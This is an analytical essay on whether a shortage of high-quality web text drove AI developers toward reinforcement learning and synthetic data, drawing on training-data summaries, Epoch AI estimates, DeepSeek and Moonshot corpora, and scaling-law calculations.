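By late 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries for its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, but could not find one for 46 other models that it thinks need one. These include gpt-oss, GPT-5.6 Sol and several versions of Claude and Gemini. The group grades summaries by a method set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). It gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and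 a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The EU has been able to enforce the requirement to publish summaries since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

California's AB 2013, as enacted in 2024, also requires developers to disclose the number of data points in their datasets, but it allows general ranges.

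The EU summaries are more informative about where the text comes from. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists Common Crawl, its own web crawler, transcripts of audio and video, non-public material from partners, and work it commissioned from experienced professionals. It says it may also use people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, if their privacy settings allow it. This is the kind of text that OpenMined accused the forecasters of overlooking. OpenAI also generated synthetic data with at least three of its earlier models. Most of this material falls outside the stock of public human text that Epoch AI estimated, and OpenAI gives no amounts for any of it.

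## Whether scarcity caused the turn to synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Between the autumn of 2024 and the summer of 2025, the leading laboratories shifted much of their effort from pretraining bigger models to reinforcement learning. This shift supports the forecasts only if a shortage of text caused it. Developers with plenty of text would have made the same change if reinforcement learning improved models more per dollar, and in that case the shift made the forecasts outdated without confirming them.

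### From o1 to GPT-5

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first prominent "reasoning model", a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it to do this with reinforcement learning. On a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning, and that the constraints on scaling this method differed substantially from those on pretraining.

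Two months later The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and gave the difficulty of finding new high-quality text as one reason.

DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model about as capable as o1, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. In July xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart showing about as much computation used for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took less computation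 to train than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI released o1 before anyone reported that the big pretraining runs were disappointing, and it must have started work on the model well before then. This timing is only weak evidence against scarcity as the cause, because laboratories can anticipate a shortage, and a forecast of one had been public since 2022. The Information had also reported in November 2023, citing one unnamed person, that a research advance at OpenAI involving computer-generated data had helped it overcome a shortage of high-quality training data.

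### The price of improvement

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument that developers turned to reinforcement learning because it was a better use of their spending. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, which covers everything done to a model afterwards. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, tripling the computation for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining, and would cost an extra $4 million instead of an extra $400 million. Developers could therefore prefer to expand post-training even if they had plenty of text.

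Epoch AI also estimated that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. It called this a rough figure, based on limited data and dependent on the benchmark.

Reinforcement learning soon becomes expensive to scale up. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories can increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining computation in September 2024, it would match pretraining after two such increases, by about May 2025. In July, xAI claimed that the two were roughly equal for Grok 4. At that point, tripling the reinforcement learning doubles the cost of the whole run, so pretraining can again be a competitive use of the money.

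OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model because, according to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 already went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users.

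One of these reasons involves a lack of data, but none involves a lack of web pages. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may not have had enough high-quality post-training data to go further, because such data takes time to design and collect.

Epoch AI inferred all this from outside the company, and it expected the pause to be temporary. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5, unless a limit on pretraining data or on tasks for reinforcement learning proved harder to get around than it thought. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its public training summary is not detailed enough to show whether pretraining has started growing again.

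If GPT-4.5 was disappointing because the extra text in its corpus was poor, it should have scored lower than its pretraining computation would predict. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a relationship between pretraining computation and benchmark scores to eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of each other. It then uses this relationship to predict the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much computation. GPT-4.5 scored on the trend or slightly above it.

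That test is sensible but lenient. Meta's models were all about the same age, whereas GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4. OpenAI had presumably improved its methods in the meantime, so GPT-4.5 should have beaten a trend based on computation alone. Worse text could have cancelled out some of that improvement and still left GPT-4.5's score on the trend line. Still, the essay makes it hard to argue that pretraining had stopped working.

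### Signs of a shortage

Moonshot has said most plainly that good text is scarce. An explainer on a Chinese technical blog describes the pretraining in *Kimi K2* as an attempt to get more out of each token as high-quality tokens become scarce. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) likewise treats Moonshot's rewriting of factual and mathematical text as a way to make each token more useful. A developer has little reason to exaggerate scarcity in a technical report, so I would give Moonshot's account more weight than executives' onstage remarks about peak data.

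AI companies have paid for text, but the sums are small compared with spending on computation. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed a licence with News Corp that the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued at more than 250 million dollars over five years. Reuters had reported in February that Google would pay Reddit about 60 million dollars a year. Both deals came before o1, as the scarcity account requires. But the News Corp licence works out at about 50 million dollars a year, or about 1 per cent of the 5 billion that OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues had expected spending on data to overtake spending on computation if data became the bottleneck, and it was nowhere near doing so. A licence can also cover more than training, including the right to show articles in a chatbot's answers and some protection against lawsuits. The deals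 are therefore better evidence that text had become difficult to access than that it was running out.

Alibaba's extraction of trillions of tokens from PDFs, and the trillions of rewritten tokens in several recent corpora, also suggest that good web text is scarce. Developers would probably not go to this trouble if equally good web pages were readily available. But rewriting takes relatively little computation. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations to generate a trillion tokens, and about as many again to process the originals. Together that is 1 per cent of the computation DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer might therefore rewrite its best pages for a modest gain even if it had plenty of others.

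DeepSeek is the clearest case of a company that turned to reinforcement learning without having run out of text. It released R1 in January 2025 and then more than doubled its corpus for V4. The added text was not all synthetic. Alibaba doubled its corpus in the seven months after OpenAI released o1.

A company with far more computation than DeepSeek could have run short of text even though DeepSeek did not. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that pretraining Kimi K2 and a later version of R1 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations each, and that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as many. That implies $3$ to $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations for GPT-4.5, for which the compute-optimal formula gives 32 to 45 trillion tokens. If the web holds only 38 trillion unique tokens of good text, as the strictest filtering of Common Crawl suggests, OpenAI would have needed about all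 of it to train GPT-4.5 without repeating any.

It could, however, have made more than one pass. Muennighoff and colleagues found that small models trained on four passes over the same text did almost as well as those trained on new text, and on that basis 12 trillion unique tokens would have been enough for a run of this size. Even with two passes, the point where practitioners say repetition starts to harm sparse models, 23 trillion would have been enough. So a shortage of text overall is unlikely to explain what happened to GPT-4.5. A more plausible explanation is a shortage of text good enough to keep improving a model at coding, where You says GPT-4.5 fell behind.

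### Tasks instead of text

In pretraining, each token of a document is the right answer to a small prediction problem, so a developer who wants more new problems needs more documents. Reinforcement learning needs a task and a way of scoring attempts at it. For R1, DeepSeek had the model make a group of attempts at each task and compared the score $r_i$ of each attempt with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

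Here $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The software raises the probability of the tokens in attempt $i$ if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative.

Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to write out solutions. A model can make thousands of attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, each thousands of tokens long, which uses computation but adds no human text to the corpus. Each attempt provides little information to learn from, because a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, however long the attempt is. Reinforcement learning therefore uses a great deal of computation and very little text. This suits a developer whose supply of chips is growing faster than its supply of documents, but it also suits any other developer with spare chips.

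The formula also explains why developers start from a pretrained model. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a task one time in ten has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts, but one that solves it one time in ten thousand has only a 0.16 per cent chance. An untrained model picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular five-token answer once in $10^{25}$ attempts.

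DeepSeek's researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3, without first training it on worked examples, and scored its answers with simple rules. The model's accuracy on the same school mathematics exam rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70. When they did much the same with a base model of 32 billion parameters, it reached only 47 per cent. They concluded that further progress might still need stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning. To the extent that stronger base models need more text, the stock of text still matters indirectly.

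Public text also provides material for the tasks. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes how Moonshot built tasks for Kimi K3, its 2026 model. Software agents search the web to expand a map of subjects, from broad fields such as chemistry down to narrow technical ideas. Moonshot's system picks subjects from the map, retrieves papers, blog posts and code about them, and uses these to write a task. In some tasks the model is given only the objective, the constraints and a way to check its work. The score depends on the final state of the computer the model worked on, not on its own report of what it did, and a second, hidden checker makes cheating harder.

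During training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computers for the model to work in, from 1.5 million different starting images, an average of 34 per image. Building that many images is also a supply problem, though a different one from finding another trillion tokens of prose. Epoch AI says the speed at which developers can build such environments is one reason reinforcement learning isn't growing even faster.

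### Moonshot's case for more pretraining

Kimi K3's technical report, published in July 2026, argues that open models have neglected pretraining. As *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarizes it, developers can use computation before they release a model, on more parameters and more data, or afterwards, on reinforcement learning and long tasks. This division is a little odd, because reinforcement learning also happens before release. Open developers had made fast progress on reinforcement learning and long tasks but had hardly increased parameters and data, and most of their models had stayed at around a trillion parameters. The report argues that if everyone applies ever better post-training to base models of the same size, open models will end up alike and the best closed models will pull further ahead.

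Moonshot decided that a larger base model was worth the expense even though it was already investing heavily in reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that further pretraining can no longer improve models. The decision also roughly matches what Epoch AI's account predicts for the period after the easy gains are gone.

It is much weaker evidence about whether text is plentiful, because the complaint is about model size and most of what Moonshot reports about data concerns using it better. According to Neurohive, Moonshot retuned the ratio of tokens to parameters, made long training documents by rearranging and joining shorter ones, and used earlier Kimi models to write examples of complex tasks. Moonshot described how it collected its data but didn't release the datasets. According to the abstract of Kimi's report, "refined training and data recipes" and changes to the model's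 design produced a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, meaning that K3 needs 2.5 times less computation to reach the same error. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters had stayed the same, K3 would also need about 1.6 times less text.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot, between the two models, further pretrained the older one, K2, on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, roughly doubling the number it had been trained on. Moonshot, which called good text scarce in 2025, thus found plenty more data within a year, though an unknown share of it was visual.

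### A bigger model on the same text

A developer that has used all the text can still enlarge its model, which by the 2024 forecast could be worth up to about a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. One can reproduce the figure from the error formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, using the values that Epoch AI obtained when it refitted it:

$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

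With 300 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal model has 15 trillion parameters. The penalty for limited parameters is then about 0.0126 and the penalty for limited text about 0.0106. Adding parameters shrinks the first towards zero but does not change the second, so it can remove at most a little over half of the combined penalty. Enlarging the model and the corpus together would take about 83 times the computation to remove that much.

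| Increase in model size and computation, text fixed at 300 trillion tokens | Equivalent increase in compute-optimal training |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 46 times |
| No limit | 83 times |

The first tenfold increase is nearly as good as ordinary scaling. After that the returns diminish, and nobody would pay for a thousandfold increase to get the benefit of a 46-fold one. In practice, then, the reprieve allows perhaps a tenfold increase, or a bit more.

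Even that may be too optimistic, because the formula comes from far smaller runs and the 300 trillion tokens are about 100 trillion read three times. Lovelace and colleagues found that the harm from repetition grows with the number of parameters per unique token. A model with 150 trillion parameters would have 1.5 per unique token, not far below the 2 to 2.8 in the small models they used to compare the formulas.

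The very large models of 2026 resemble this plan mainly in their headline parameter counts. Besides Kimi K3, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists a sparse flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters that was previewed three days after K3. The table compares successive flagships from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

| | DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | Kimi K2 to K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.67 to 1.6 trillion (2.4 times) | 1.04 to 2.78 trillion (2.7 times) |
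| Active parameters | 37 to 49 billion (1.3 times) | 33 to 104 billion (3.2 times) |
| Pretraining tokens | 15 to 33 trillion (2.2 times) | 15.5 trillion for K2 |

DeepSeek did not hold its text fixed. Its corpus grew faster than its models' active parameter count. Moonshot might have come closer to the plan. Its launch post and abstract give no token count for K3, but the model's size allows an estimate of how much text it could use. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, counting only active parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens would be enough. The comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests that the best ratio for a model about as sparse as K3 might be 240 tokens per active parameter, or 25 trillion tokens in all. If Moonshot used much less than that, it trained a larger model than that ratio would call for with its amount of text. Applied to total parameters, the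 Chinchilla ratio would call for 56 trillion tokens, more than any published corpus.

Both companies are far from the situation Villalobos and colleagues described. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the effective stock, and K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, less than a hundredth of the 15 trillion in the calculation. K3 would need 61 trillion training tokens to match the computation used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model from 2024. Both companies train large models with modest amounts of computation, so chips seem to limit them more than text does.

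### An observation that would separate the accounts

The turn to reinforcement learning can't by itself show whether scarcity was the cause, because it would be expected under both accounts. How developers return to scaling pretraining will be more informative. Under the compute-optimal rule, a laboratory that increases its pretraining computation tenfold should increase both parameters and text about 3.2-fold. If the text is available, its corpus of unique human text should grow by roughly that factor. If it isn't, most of the extra computation will go into parameters and repeated passes over the same text, and the laboratory's spending on text will become noticeable next to its spending on chips.

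To check whether scarcity caused the turn, an outsider would need the pretraining computation, active parameters and unique human tokens for two successive flagship models from the same laboratory, preferably a closed one. Total token counts wouldn't be enough, because repeated and synthetic text can raise them whether or not human text is scarce. Both models should also date from after mid-2025, when reinforcement learning had lost most of its initial price advantage. With earlier models, the laboratory might have stopped adding human text only because reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve them.
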